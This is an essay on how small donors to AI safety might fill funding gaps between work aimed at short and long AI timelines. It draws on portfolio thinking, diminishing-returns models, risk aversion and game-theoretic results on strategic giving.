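# Filling gaps in the AI safety field's portfolio: a strategy for small donors

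## The advice and where it comes from

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research on building systems that do what people want, and work on laws, institutions and AI companies' internal policies. A few large grantmakers and many more individual donors fund it, and they disagree about how much time the field has left.

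An AI timeline is a forecast, best given as a probability distribution, of when AI will have transformative effects. Writers define that threshold differently. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets it at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The definition is loose, since these could happen years apart. Ord uses it because many plans have to produce results before that point, and the upheaval is likely to disrupt the ones that don't.

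People who expect that point within a few years have short timelines, and those who expect it to take ten years or more have long ones. A forecast usually comes with opinions about which work is worth doing, and the two together make up a timeline worldview.

The advice to donors is to look at the whole field before choosing a side:

1. Estimate the actual split, meaning how all the money and labour in AI safety (the field-wide portfolio) now divides between short-timeline and long-timeline work.
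2. Decide on the ideal split, the division that the field ought to have.
3. Give to whichever side falls short.

Suppose the field spends $100 million a year, $80 million of it on short-timeline work (the figures are invented). A donor who thinks the right split is 60% short-timeline and 40% long-timeline sees a $20 million gap in long-timeline work. If she has $5,000, the gap-filling advice is to give all of it to long-timeline work, even though she would put most of the field's money into short-timeline work if she controlled it. She counts as a small donor because no gift of hers could close the gap.

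### Why the date changes what is worth funding

Policy work inside AI developers, such as drafting the safety rules that a company follows when it trains and releases its next model, is worth most if today's leading companies still lead when transformative AI arrives. That is reasonably likely if it arrives in 2028, but much less likely if it arrives in 2035. Ord points out that a burst bubble could by then have eliminated the overextended first movers, and that large language models did not exist nine years before the essay.

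Founding a research field, by contrast, is more useful if transformative AI is many years away. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord recalls not knowing what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, but the effort would have achieved almost nothing if transformative AI had arrived within two years. The same applies to training students. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told an audience that anyone planning to start research only after a computer science degree and a doctorate in machine learning would be too late if AI was less than ten years away.

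The two kinds of work can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt's example is a campaign to tell everyone that AI is definitely five years away. If it takes twenty-five, then by year fifteen a lot of people will have heard that claim before and won't want to listen.

AI timelines that counted as short in 2015 now count as long, which makes the older literature easy to misread. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt described AI as coming "soon" if it arrived within two decades, and wrote that almost everyone thought a later date much more likely. Ord, following an essay by Helen Toner, notes that many staunch believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

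### From single-player thinking to a portfolio

The question of how to divide effort between earlier and later work goes back at least to July 2014, when Ord wrote an essay on the timing of work against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Ord mostly favoured building capacity first, because research on a specific danger decades ahead may well address the wrong problem, while an hour spent building a movement early could lead to a hundred hours of work later.

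Ord then added to the essay a complication that Cotton-Barratt had raised: nobody knows when AI will come, and if it comes early, each extra person counts for more because few will have had time to work on the problem. In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt concluded that the field might want a portfolio of separate efforts for the early and late cases rather than one strategy for both, and suspected that the early case was getting too little effort.

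Most of the elements are already there: a view of the whole field, a division of its effort and a suspected shortfall. An account of what one person should do when other people notice and react is missing, and that part came from career advice.

80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. Its article *The value of coordination* (2016) introduced the phrase "single player approach" for the common practice of judging your impact by comparing the world where you act with the world where you don't, while holding everyone else's actions constant. *Doing good together*, the longer article that replaced it in 2018, shows how this habit can lead donors to overestimate or underestimate their impact. Suppose a research institute is $100,000 short. A single-player donor may think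 a gift makes all the difference, when other donors would have filled the gap in time. Or the donor may think the gift makes no difference because others will pay anyway, and miss that paying now frees those others to fund something else.

The alternative is the "portfolio approach", a name 80,000 Hours credits to Cotton-Barratt. It treats the community as something close to a single agent, and it also has three steps: listing the opportunities good enough for the community to take, working out the ideal allocation of people across them, and asking what you can do individually to move the community towards that allocation over the coming years. Ben Todd, the organisation's co-founder, had described the same idea a year earlier in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (Todd, 2017). He imagined thousands of people and thousands of roles, with each person looking for the move that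 brings the community closer to the best match between them.

This advice can lead people to work outside the cause they rank highest. Greg Lewis, a doctor, thought AI risk might be the bigger priority in general, but he went to work on pandemics because the community lacked people with medical training. A rough idea of the ideal allocation is enough to start. 80,000 Hours offered one for the effective altruism community, with 40% of effort in the most effective problem area, 23% in the next one or two, and the rest spread more thinly. It warned that any of these numbers could easily move by ten points or more.

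Cotton-Barratt combined the two strands in a 2017 talk, nine years before Ord's essay on broad timelines. He divided the future into four scenarios, with AI arriving in under 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later, and considered some simpler strategies before choosing a portfolio. One was to do things that seem good under every scenario, but this is likely to miss the best opportunities, since some are only visible when you think about one scenario concretely. Another was to plan for the most likely scenario, but this ignores leverage, which is how much good a year of work does if a given scenario happens.

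A better approach is to multiply likelihood by leverage and go where the product is highest. Cotton-Barratt thought this would give the right result in theory, provided that everyone did the calculation properly and redid it as other people acted. But leverage varies between opportunities, even for the same person, and changes as people take the good ones. So Cotton-Barratt ended the talk by proposing that the community discuss the probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together, and agree as far as it can on an ideal portfolio. Individuals should then ask how the community is deviating from that portfolio and what they can do to correct it.

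Ariel Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* applied similar reasoning to money and to whole causes. It argued that a donor should give only to the cause that the big funders most underfund, judged by the donor's own values. "Open Phil" is Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Simnegar divided causes into global health, animal welfare and the long-term future, and did not use AI timelines in the argument.

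### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's 2026 essay brought the portfolio question back to AI timelines when people in the field were mostly arguing about which side was right. Ord's central claim is that this is the wrong argument to have. Experts have disagreed for years and still do, so he thinks people should adopt a broad probability distribution over dates.

One of Ord's two reasons is respect for other people's judgment. To hold a narrow range of years, you have to think it very unlikely that an equally smart and informed person sees the matter more clearly than you do, but between equals that happens about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, with evidence and habits of thought that no single person is well placed to judge.

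The other reason is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

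This second reason seems stronger. A reader can reject the first by denying that the dissenters are equals, but someone who defers to Kokotajlo still gets a range of a quarter of a century. Ord also cites surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, whose combined forecasts stretched from years to centuries. These surveys are weaker evidence of how wide a forecast should be now, because the predicted timelines shortened by about 30% between the two.

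Ord divides Kokotajlo's broad distribution by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the term that began in 2025, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Even the most likely term has only a 35% chance, so someone who plans only for that term will probably be wrong about the timing. One person can do little to prepare for several dates at once, since nobody can take a policy job at an AI company this year and also spend the next five years on a doctorate. Different people in a field can do both, so Ord thinks the uncertainty matters even more for collective planning than for individual plans, and asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the whole portfolio. Ord tentatively suspects that the people who care most about AI risk do too little to prepare for the later dates.

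None of this determines the ideal split. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability of each timeline from the leverage of work aimed at it. Someone could fully accept Kokotajlo's curve and still want nearly all the money to go to work aimed at short timelines, if that work did many times more good. But a broad distribution does mean that the calculation has to include the other dates.

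### Where the sources part ways

All of these writers think in terms of a portfolio, but they do not give an individual donor the same advice.

The sharpest conflict is with 80,000 Hours. On donations, *Doing good together* describes a strategy very close to gap-filling, in which you predict where others will give and then fill the best gap they leave, and classes it as single-player thinking. 80,000 Hours accepts this strategy where other donors won't respond to what you do. Within a community it expects trouble, because each donor has a reason to wait and see whether somebody else pays. It recommends that donors in a community split the cost in proportion to what they give. If two donors agree that an organisation should get $100, and one gives $200 a year in total while the other gives $100, the first pays about $66 and the second about $33. Or a donor can fund anything that clearly meets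 the community's bar, up to half of what it needs, without trying to guess what others will do. On investments, though, 80,000 Hours in effect recommends gap-filling. If other donors are taking too little risk with the money they plan to give later, it says you should take extra risk to bring the overall level closer to the ideal.

Ord's position differs again. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a long interview with him and was published by 80,000 Hours in August 2026. Ord wants somebody to be preparing for each plausible date, but doesn't think every individual has to hedge. In his view, people who are placed to achieve something now should keep at it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. This rule bases the choice between short and long timelines on a person's opportunities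 and doesn't consider which of the two is underfunded.

The timeline version of the advice combines and extends ideas from two sources. The scenarios and the idea that individuals should correct the community's deviations come from Cotton-Barratt, and the instruction to put a whole gift on one side comes from Simnegar. The extension is to measure how AI safety money divides by timeline and then send a small donor's whole budget to whichever side is short. Ord's essay gives a reason to care about the division but not this rule for acting on it. Anyone who cites the portfolio approach in support of the rule should add that 80,000 Hours recommends something else for donors.

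People who follow the advice must decide who sets the ideal split. Cotton-Barratt would have the community work it out together, while Simnegar's donor consults only her own values. Under Simnegar's approach, two donors looking at the same funding figures can reach opposite conclusions about which area is underfunded.

Donors who offset other donors' choices also have to decide how much weight to give those donors' judgments. If a donor moves her ideal split towards what the others believe, their beliefs count twice, once in their grants and again in hers. If she ignores their beliefs, her gift works to cancel theirs, which one commenter on Simnegar's post found somewhat uncooperative.

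## Why a small donor would give everything to one side

The case for putting a whole gift on one side begins with an investing example in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*. Alice is a cautious investor who prefers a mix of 70% stocks and 30% bonds. She and nine other managers each have $1 million to invest as they like. The combined $10 million stays invested for ten years, and then the ten share the profits or losses equally. The other nine tell Alice they are buying only stocks.

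If Alice splits her million 70/30 between stocks and bonds, the mix she prefers, the pool will be 97% stocks and 3% bonds. If she buys only bonds, it will be 90% stocks and 10% bonds, which is as close to 70/30 as she can get it. So she should buy only bonds, although she would put most of the money into stocks if she ran the whole pool.

The argument depends on Alice caring about the whole pool rather than her own share. The profit-sharing arrangement ensures that she does. If each manager kept the returns on their own million, Alice could ignore the others and buy 70/30. Simnegar thinks donors should care about the whole pool too, because the people a charity helps don't care whose money paid for the help.

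### How large a budget the rule covers

Suppose the AI safety field spends $150 million a year on short-timeline work and $50 million on long-timeline work (invented figures again), and a donor's ideal split is 60% short-timeline and 40% long-timeline. Long-timeline work should then get $80 million of the $200 million, so the gap is $30 million. The donor's $100,000 would fill about 0.3% of it.

A donor rich enough to close the gap should at some point start funding both sides. That point comes later than $30 million, because her own gift makes the field bigger and raises what 40% of it comes to. Write S and L for the current short-timeline and long-timeline amounts, and λ for the ideal long share. If she gives her whole budget b to the long side, its share becomes (L + b)/(S + L + b). Setting that equal to λ and solving for b gives the largest budget that should all go to one side:

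b = (λ(S + L) − L) / (1 − λ)

Here that comes to (0.4 × 200 − 50) / 0.6 = 50, or $50 million. Giving that much to the long side would leave the field with $150 million for short timelines and $100 million for long ones, a 60/40 split. A donor with less should give it all to the long side, and a donor with more should split the excess 60/40.

For someone with $100,000, splitting makes sense only if long-timeline work already gets between $79.94 million and $80.04 million of the $200 million. Nobody knows the field's spending that precisely, so in practice she should never split. She doesn't need a good estimate of the gap either, since she would do the same thing whether it was $10 million or $60 million. She only needs to know which side is underfunded relative to her ideal split. Her whole gift goes to long-timeline work if she thinks it should get 26% of the field's money, and to short-timeline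 work if she thinks the figure should be 24%.

Landsburg (1997) applied the same reasoning to ordinary charity in *Giving your all*. He imagined someone who plans to give first to the aid agency CARE and then to the American Cancer Society. Hearing that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE wouldn't make this person switch to the American Cancer Society, so having personally given $100 to CARE shouldn't either.

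*The one charity theorem* makes the point with calculus. Any smooth measure of the good done, u, is approximately linear for small enough gifts. If X lists the amounts a donor gives to each charity, then u(X) ≈ u(0) + ∇u · X, where ∇u lists the good that the next dollar does at each one. The donor maximizes this by giving everything to the charity where the next dollar does the most good. This holds even if she is unsure which charity that is, because she can account for her uncertainty in u and act on her best guess.

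The theorem fails if a gift is large compared with what the recipient can use, or if reaching a known amount triggers something, such as a project going ahead. A donor with $100,000 is small compared with the whole field but not with a programme that needs only $50,000 (an example from *Dialogue on donation splitting*). She may well fund two or three projects, but they should normally all be on the same side.

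Landsburg's thought experiment is consistent with gap-filling, where the choice of cause depends entirely on what other people give, because the two involve different amounts of money. As Econlib (2008) put Landsburg's point, an ordinary donor's gifts won't turn the most important cause in the world into the second most important. But $100 million from other people might change that ranking.

### What the gap stands for

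A funding gap matters only as a stand-in for marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. How good a stand-in it is depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money on one side adds the same amount of good. The field's total value is then

V = p_S log S + p_L log L

where the weights p_S and p_L add up to 1. Each weight combines the probability of a timeline with the leverage of work aimed at it, the two factors that Forethought distinguishes. The best way to divide a fixed total is in proportion to the weights, so a donor whose ideal split is 60/40 has weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

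The value of the next dollar on either side is that side's weight divided by its current spending. This is 0.6/150 = 0.004 for short-timeline work and 0.4/50 = 0.008 for long-timeline work, so a long-timeline dollar does twice as much good. A donor who splits her own $100,000 60/40, copying her ideal for the field, does only 70% as much good as she would by giving it all to long-timeline work. The advantage shrinks as new money goes to the long side and disappears after $50 million, which matches the limit from the budget formula. It is also small when the actual split is close to the ideal one, so a donor who gets the direction of a small gap wrong doesn't lose much.

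Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. It applies to a field with many separate problems, where about as many take ten days as take a hundred or a thousand, and where there is no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution does. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit. If they can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns diminish a little more slowly. In one worked example, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns.

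Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The argument also doesn't cover fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Both limits matter for AI safety because much of the case for long-timeline work is that it can start new fields.

Other curves are possible. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* compares two that Open Philanthropy has used. By default, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, which means that doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar. In 2021, it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, with a curve on which doubling the money lowers that value by about 23%.

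How fast returns diminish matters a lot. The table varies only this rate, keeping the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 and the spending at $150 million and $50 million.

| Returns | Ideal short/long split | Value of a long-timeline dollar, if a short-timeline dollar is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 60/40 | 2.00 |
| GiveWell curve | about 75/25 | 1.01 |
| Constant | 100/0 | 0.67 |

On the GiveWell curve, the field's actual split is already almost ideal, so the gap disappears. With constant returns, a donor would give every dollar to the side with the larger weight, regardless of what others give. If leverage is equal, that is the more likely side.

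A donor who thinks short timelines are 60% likely can conclude that short-timelines work should get 60% of the money only if leverage is equal and returns are logarithmic. If she is confident of the 60/40 ideal for some other reason, she can be more confident in favouring the long side, because that follows from any curve of diminishing returns with the same shape on both sides. On the GiveWell curve, though, the advantage is about 1.3 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. That curve may not suit AI safety, since global health has very large organisations that can absorb a lot of money.

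### Percentages, amounts and projects

One commenter on Simnegar's post objected that a donor who wants to do the most expected good shouldn't care about percentages, because diminishing returns depend on how many dollars an area has already received. If Open Philanthropy is a minor funder in some area, its choices there hardly affect what an individual should do, even if they look lopsided.

The timeline example shows this. Suppose one funder gives its entire budget to short-timeline work, so its own split is 100/0 whatever the budget's size. If the budget is $100 million, the funder accounts for the whole imbalance. If it is $1 million, the field would look almost the same without that funder, and a long-timeline dollar would be worth 1.99 times as much as a short-timeline dollar instead of twice as much.

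The field's percentages can also mislead, because they don't show how much money each side has. If both sides had ten times as much, the split would still be 75/25 and a long-timeline dollar would still be worth twice a short-timeline one, but each dollar would do a tenth as much good. The donor might then do more good by giving outside AI safety. The amounts also depend on which money is counted as part of the field.

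Another commenter went further and doubted that a portfolio was the right thing to look at. The commenter argued that when people call an area underfunded, they usually mean it has good projects nobody is paying for, which you find out by comparing projects. "Maybe we're more private equity than index fund," the commenter wrote. Simnegar agreed and explained that the post used whole causes for simplicity.

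With logarithmic returns, the gap in the example means that a dollar given to the usual next project does twice as much good on the long-timeline side as on the short-timeline side. Projects can easily differ by more than that. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* models them with a power law, under which a few are many times better than most. If a donor finds a short-timeline project three times as good as the usual next project on that side, and nothing special on the long-timeline side, she should fund the short-timeline project despite the gap.

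She should also ask why the project still needs money. Cotton-Barratt noted in a comment on *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* that if altruistic funders were efficient, they would already have funded the best opportunities, and the best remaining ones would be about equally good. An outstanding project is especially likely to have a funder already if it is on the side with $150 million to spend. A donor who knows something funders don't, such as a researcher who has seen a colleague's unpublished work, has good reason to back the project, but other donors will probably do better to start from the gap.

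### Whose risk?

Diminishing returns are one reason to want the field to fund both sides. Simnegar gives another, risk aversion. Simnegar expects work on the long-term future to do the most good on average and would give it the largest share of the community's money, but also wants a substantial portion spent on reducing suffering in the near term. Simnegar thinks animal welfare work does that most cheaply and is further below its proper share of funding than work on the long-term future is, and so concludes that it is best to give only to animal welfare.

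The commenter who objected to percentages also found this inconsistent. If risk aversion is a good reason for a large funder to spread its grants, it should be a good reason for an individual to spread hers. It seemed "very arbitrary" to the commenter to insist that the community as a whole must achieve something while not minding if your own gift achieves nothing.

The comparison may be wrong about large funders. They can spend enough in one area to use up the best opportunities, so they have to spread their grants even if they don't mind risk. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* distinguishes this from risk aversion and notes that Open Philanthropy has said it isn't inherently risk-averse. A small donor's gift is too small to use up the best opportunities on either side, so she doesn't have this reason to split it.

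A risk-averse donor's best choice depends greatly on what she is afraid of losing. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) considers someone with $200 to give to charities A and B. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity turns out to be effective and 1 unit if it doesn't. Suppose exactly one of them is effective, with even odds, much as AI will arrive either early or late. Giving everything to A does either 2 or 4 units of good, while giving $100 to each does 3 for certain. Both options average 3 units, but Buchak argues that it can be rational to give extra weight to the worse outcomes, and a donor who does so will split her money.

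Now suppose other people have already given $200 to A. If the donor splits her money, the total good done will be either 5 or 7 units. If she gives everything to B, it will be 6 for certain. She split her money before because she was cautious, and for the same reason she would now give everything to B.

In Buchak's general version, a donor gives everything to B when the other donors' gifts to A exceed their gifts to B by at least her whole budget. In the timeline example, the gap is $100 million and the donor has $100,000, so she easily meets this condition. Buchak's example also has constant returns, so the logarithmic argument for gap-filling doesn't apply. It assumes that both charities are equally likely to be effective. A donor who thinks short timelines are more likely would need to be cautious enough to outweigh that difference in likelihood before giving everything to the other side.

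This explains most of what the commenter found arbitrary. A funder that provides most of the field's money can keep the field's overall portfolio balanced only by spreading its own grants, while a small donor can help balance it by giving everything to whichever side other funders have left underfunded.

Splitting makes sense for people who want to be sure that their own gift achieves something. They care about their own share as well as the pool, so they reject the premise of Alice's example. Simnegar admits to feeling this way to some extent. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that being risk-averse in this way conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

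In one of their examples, a coin toss decides how well the world goes. If a donor does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Gift A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Gift B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose B, because both gifts have the same chance of leaving the world at 10, and B's other outcome is better than A's. A donor who is sufficiently averse to making no difference will choose A.

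The problem gets worse when several people think like this. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none. If both donors choose the risky option, exactly one of their projects will succeed, so together they would be certain to save four lives and do no harm. But if each wants to be sure of making a difference, both choose the safe project, and the result is certain to be worse because they save the same number of lives but also do some harm.

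Timeline bets resemble the risky projects, because work that is badly timed if AI comes early is often well timed if it comes late. A donor who splits her gift to ensure that some of it counts does less to balance the field than she would by giving everything to work suited to long timelines.

Not everyone accepts these arguments. *Better difference-making views* describes versions of the desire to make a difference that would avoid the problems, for instance by no longer comparing every option with doing nothing. By contrast, Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion altogether when the choice affects other people's welfare. If Snowden is right, the only reason to fill gaps is diminishing returns, and a donor who thinks returns are close to constant should back the side with the larger weight even if it already has most of the money.

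Buchak mentions a result by Christian Tarsney that can support the same conclusion without rejecting risk aversion. If outcomes in the rest of the world are uncertain enough, in a technical sense, then even a cautious donor should choose the gift with the higher expected value, because the risk in her own gift hardly affects the overall risk. The future of AI might be uncertain enough for this result to apply.

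### When large funders have better options

Alice can buy the same bonds as anyone else, but a small donor can't fund every project that a large funder can. A commenter on Simnegar's post pointed out that some projects are hard to judge without consulting experts at length, and others can succeed only with a large and guaranteed stream of money. A donor might be right that the field neglects long-timeline work and still have no good way of funding it herself. Building a new research field over ten years, for example, needs steady support that a $100,000 donor can't promise. If the long-timeline projects open to her are less than half as good as the ones a large funder could support, and her short-timeline options are no worse than a large funder's, the factor-of-two advantage is gone.

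Another commenter suggested that donors could "top up" Open Philanthropy's grants, and Simnegar agreed. A donor who does this relies on the funder's staff to pick projects within an area, and disagrees only about how much the area should get. Simnegar added the condition that the donor should believe the funder is trying to maximise expected value within that area. To fill the gap in the example, the donor would look for long-timeline projects that already have a large grant and could use more. The gift helps less if the funder reacts by giving less next time.

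Topping up isn't always the best a small donor can do. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written by the Long-Term Future Fund, notes that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, which left out people and organisations who needed less. The fund was arguing for its own role, but one of Simnegar's commenters had similarly said that small donors should look for groups too new or too small for the big funders. Simnegar replied that small organisations apply to large grantmakers too, and that a grantmaker's full-time staff can usually judge them better. The commenter then backed down.

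The commenter may have conceded too quickly. The grantmaker's better judgment doesn't help a project that is too small for it to fund. A donor who finds a promising long-timeline project of that size could fund it herself or give to a fund that makes small grants.

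## What happens when many donors fill gaps at once

The case for giving everything to one side depends on other people's giving staying fixed, but those people may have read the same advice. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer and board member of the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, raised this problem in a comment on Simnegar's post.

Kaufman's version of Alice's pool has 100 managers with equal sums to invest. Fifty want the pool to be all stocks, and fifty want an even split between stocks and bonds. If each manager buys the mix they want the pool to have, the pool ends up 75% stocks and 25% bonds. If they all follow Simnegar's advice, the even-split managers buy only bonds and get the 50/50 pool they wanted. The all-stocks managers can't offset this, because all their money is already in stocks.

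Kaufman felt that 75/25 was essentially the right result if the two groups are equally likely to be correct, and called the 50/50 result adversarial. Whether the even-split managers make an error of judgment by overriding the others is a separate question from where the pool ends up. The second question belongs to game theory, and economists had worked out most of the answer before Simnegar wrote.

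### Where the pool settles

When everyone has the same amount to give, the share of the pool in stocks is the average of the managers' individual shares. Independent giving therefore works like a mean rule, which sets a shared budget by averaging everyone's proposals. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the weakness of this rule. Someone who wants a 60/40 division can propose 100/0 to pull the average closer to 60/40. A gap-filling donor likewise skews their own giving to move the overall division closer to the one they want.

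Some governments let taxpayers direct part of their taxes. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, households choose whether their property tax pays for public schools or separate Catholic ones, and French companies choose which colleges or training programmes receive their training tax. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2003), Renault and Trannoy worked out what happens when taxpayers make such choices strategically.

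Suppose a taxpayer has a view about what share Catholic schools should get. If other people's taxes already give the schools more than that, she gives them nothing. If the schools are short by less than her tax bill, she makes up the difference. If they are short by more, she gives them her whole tax bill. In a large population, hardly anyone's tax bill is big enough to make up the difference, so nearly everyone gives all or nothing. Simnegar reaches the same rule for small donors by a different argument.

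Everyone who wants the pool to hold more stocks than it ends up with puts all their money into stocks, and everyone who wants it to hold fewer buys none. So the percentage of the pool in stocks has to equal the percentage of the money that belongs to people who want more stocks than that. In Kaufman's example, the pool settles at 50% stocks. It can't stay at 40%, because all 100 managers want more, and it can't stay at 60%, because the 50 managers who want more than that have only half the money.

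Renault and Trannoy give an exact formula for this. With n equal contributors, the outcome is the median of a list containing their n ideal percentages and the evenly spaced points 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n−1)/n. Each point k/n is the share one side would get if k people gave everything to it and the rest gave everything to the other side.

Their example has four people with ideals of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The added points are 25%, 50% and 75%, and the median of the seven numbers is 50%. The two people who want more than 50% give their full contribution, and the other two give nothing. Honest giving would also have averaged 50%, so in this case strategy changes what each person gives but not the total.

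With 100 managers, the list has 199 numbers, so the median is the hundredth. The points from 1% to 49% fill the first 49 places. The next 51 places are all 50%, from the fifty managers whose ideal is an even split and the added point at 50%. The hundredth number is therefore 50%, which confirms the 50/50 result.

In this example, the even-split managers have just enough money to get the split they want. If one of them switched to all stocks, the pool would settle at 51% stocks. With 60 all-stocks managers and 40 even-split ones, honest giving produces 80% stocks and gap-filling produces 60%, so neither group gets its ideal. The even-split managers get theirs only if they have at least half the money, because they can't push stocks below the share that the all-stocks managers' money buys.

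There is a little evidence that real contributors go to extremes. Renault and Trannoy (2011) report in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that French firms, particularly small ones, typically give their whole training tax to a single institution, although they can support as many as they like. That fits the theory, but a small firm might also do this to save paperwork or because it recruits from one college. Experiments on shared budgets are a better test.

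### Who gains from it

Gap-filling helps people with moderate views most. An all-stocks manager has no room to exaggerate, while an even-split manager can go from half bonds to all bonds. Renault and Trannoy work out how far this can move the result when there are many contributors. If μ is the average of everyone's ideals, the outcome y lies in this range:

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ

The outcome can be anywhere from 29% to 71% when the average ideal is 50%, and from 50% to 87% when it is 75%. Kaufman's example is therefore the most extreme case for its average, and its shift of 25 percentage points is the largest the formula allows for any average. (Renault and Trannoy give the maximum as 21 points in their introduction, but that is the maximum for an average of 50%.) Most disagreements among donors should produce smaller shifts.

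In AI safety, the donors most like the even-split managers are those who accept Ord's case for broad timelines and want a mixed field. If they fill gaps while people who feel sure of one date fund work suited to that date, the field will end up closer to the mix the gap-fillers want than if it matched the average of everyone's honest opinions.

It would be hard to design a fair rule that prevents this. Freeman and colleagues looked for rules that combine budget proposals without ever rewarding lying, and that divide the money proportionally when each voter wants all of it to go to a single use. If 70% of voters want everything to go to parks and 30% want everything to go to schools, for example, the split should be 70/30. They proved that, for two uses of money, the median formula above is the only such rule that also treats voters alike and responds smoothly to their proposals. If Kaufman's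 100 managers all answer honestly, that formula gives 50/50.

So 75/25 will survive only if the even-split managers hold back voluntarily or something limits what they can do. Italy, Portugal and Spain limit how much of their tax people can redirect, and Renault and Trannoy suggest such limits to curb the power of people in the middle. If no manager could hold more than half their money in bonds, Kaufman's pool would return to 75/25. But the limit would also restrict anyone who sincerely wanted the pool to be all bonds.

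Donors have unequal budgets, so the weighted version of the formula counts money instead of people. Suppose one large funder has 60% of the AI safety field's money and wants the field to spend 80% on short-timeline work. Small donors have the other 40% and want the field to spend 50% on it.

| What they do | Field's short-timeline share |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives according to their own ideal | 68% |
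| Small donors fill gaps and the funder doesn't react | 50% |
| Everyone fills gaps | 60% |

If the funder ignores the small donors' strategy, the donors get exactly what they want. If it reacts, it moves all its money to short-timeline work, and the donors move all of theirs to long-timeline work. Everyone then funds only one side, although nobody wants a one-sided field. The funder's grants also become a poor guide to its opinions, because someone who saw only its 100/0 split would not guess that it wanted 80/20.

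### A contest over influence

When another commenter asked whether gap-filling combines people's information better or worse than plain giving, Simnegar compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Simnegar wrote that if everyone else fills gaps and you don't, your values may count for much less than is fair.

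The large funder's case shows that the warning is right, but the comparison is wrong for a pool with two uses. The even-split managers prefer 50/50 to 75/25, and the all-stocks managers prefer 75/25. Going back to honest giving would help one group at the other's expense, so there is no deal that both would accept.

Marc Bilodeau proved a stronger result in a 1994 study of Canadian school taxes, which Renault and Trannoy summarise. When taxpayers decide where their own taxes go, there is only one equilibrium outcome, and no group of taxpayers can change how its members give in a way that benefits all of them. With two uses, for example, people who want more of one are already giving it everything they have, so they can't give it more by joining forces. A group that includes people from both sides can't agree on which use should get more.

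Bilodeau also argued that letting households direct their taxes helped limit conflict over Canada's Catholic minority. That makes sense if each side can count on keeping at least what its own taxes pay for.

Unlike taxpayers, donors can stop contributing. A donor who sees other people cancelling out her gifts may decide to support something outside AI safety, or nothing at all. Bilodeau's result covers how people divide a fixed sum, so it doesn't account for this loss. If gap-filling drives away a lot of money, it could leave both sides with less.

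Kaufman doesn't think every gap reflects a contest between donors. Kaufman noted that Open Philanthropy withdrew from some areas because its main backer, Good Ventures, wanted to pick its battles, not because it had concluded that those areas deserved less money. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, said he was "explicitly pro-funding by others", so a donor who fills a gap like that isn't working against anyone.

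### Overshooting and secrecy

All these results depend on donors correctly predicting what everyone else will do. If they don't, they can overshoot. In the earlier example, with $150 million on the short side, $50 million on the long side and a 60/40 ideal, the long side needed another $50 million to reach the ideal. Suppose the people who follow the gap-filling advice have $80 million between them. If each looks at last year's figures and gives everything to long-timeline work, the field ends up at $150 million and $130 million, or about 54/46, which is a larger long-timeline share than any of them wanted.

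To reach 60/40, the donors need to put $62 million into long-timeline work and $18 million into short-timeline work. The theory determines only these totals, not which of several like-minded donors should switch. Even if each donor is small, the group may be large enough to close the gap, so each needs to know roughly how many others are following the same advice.

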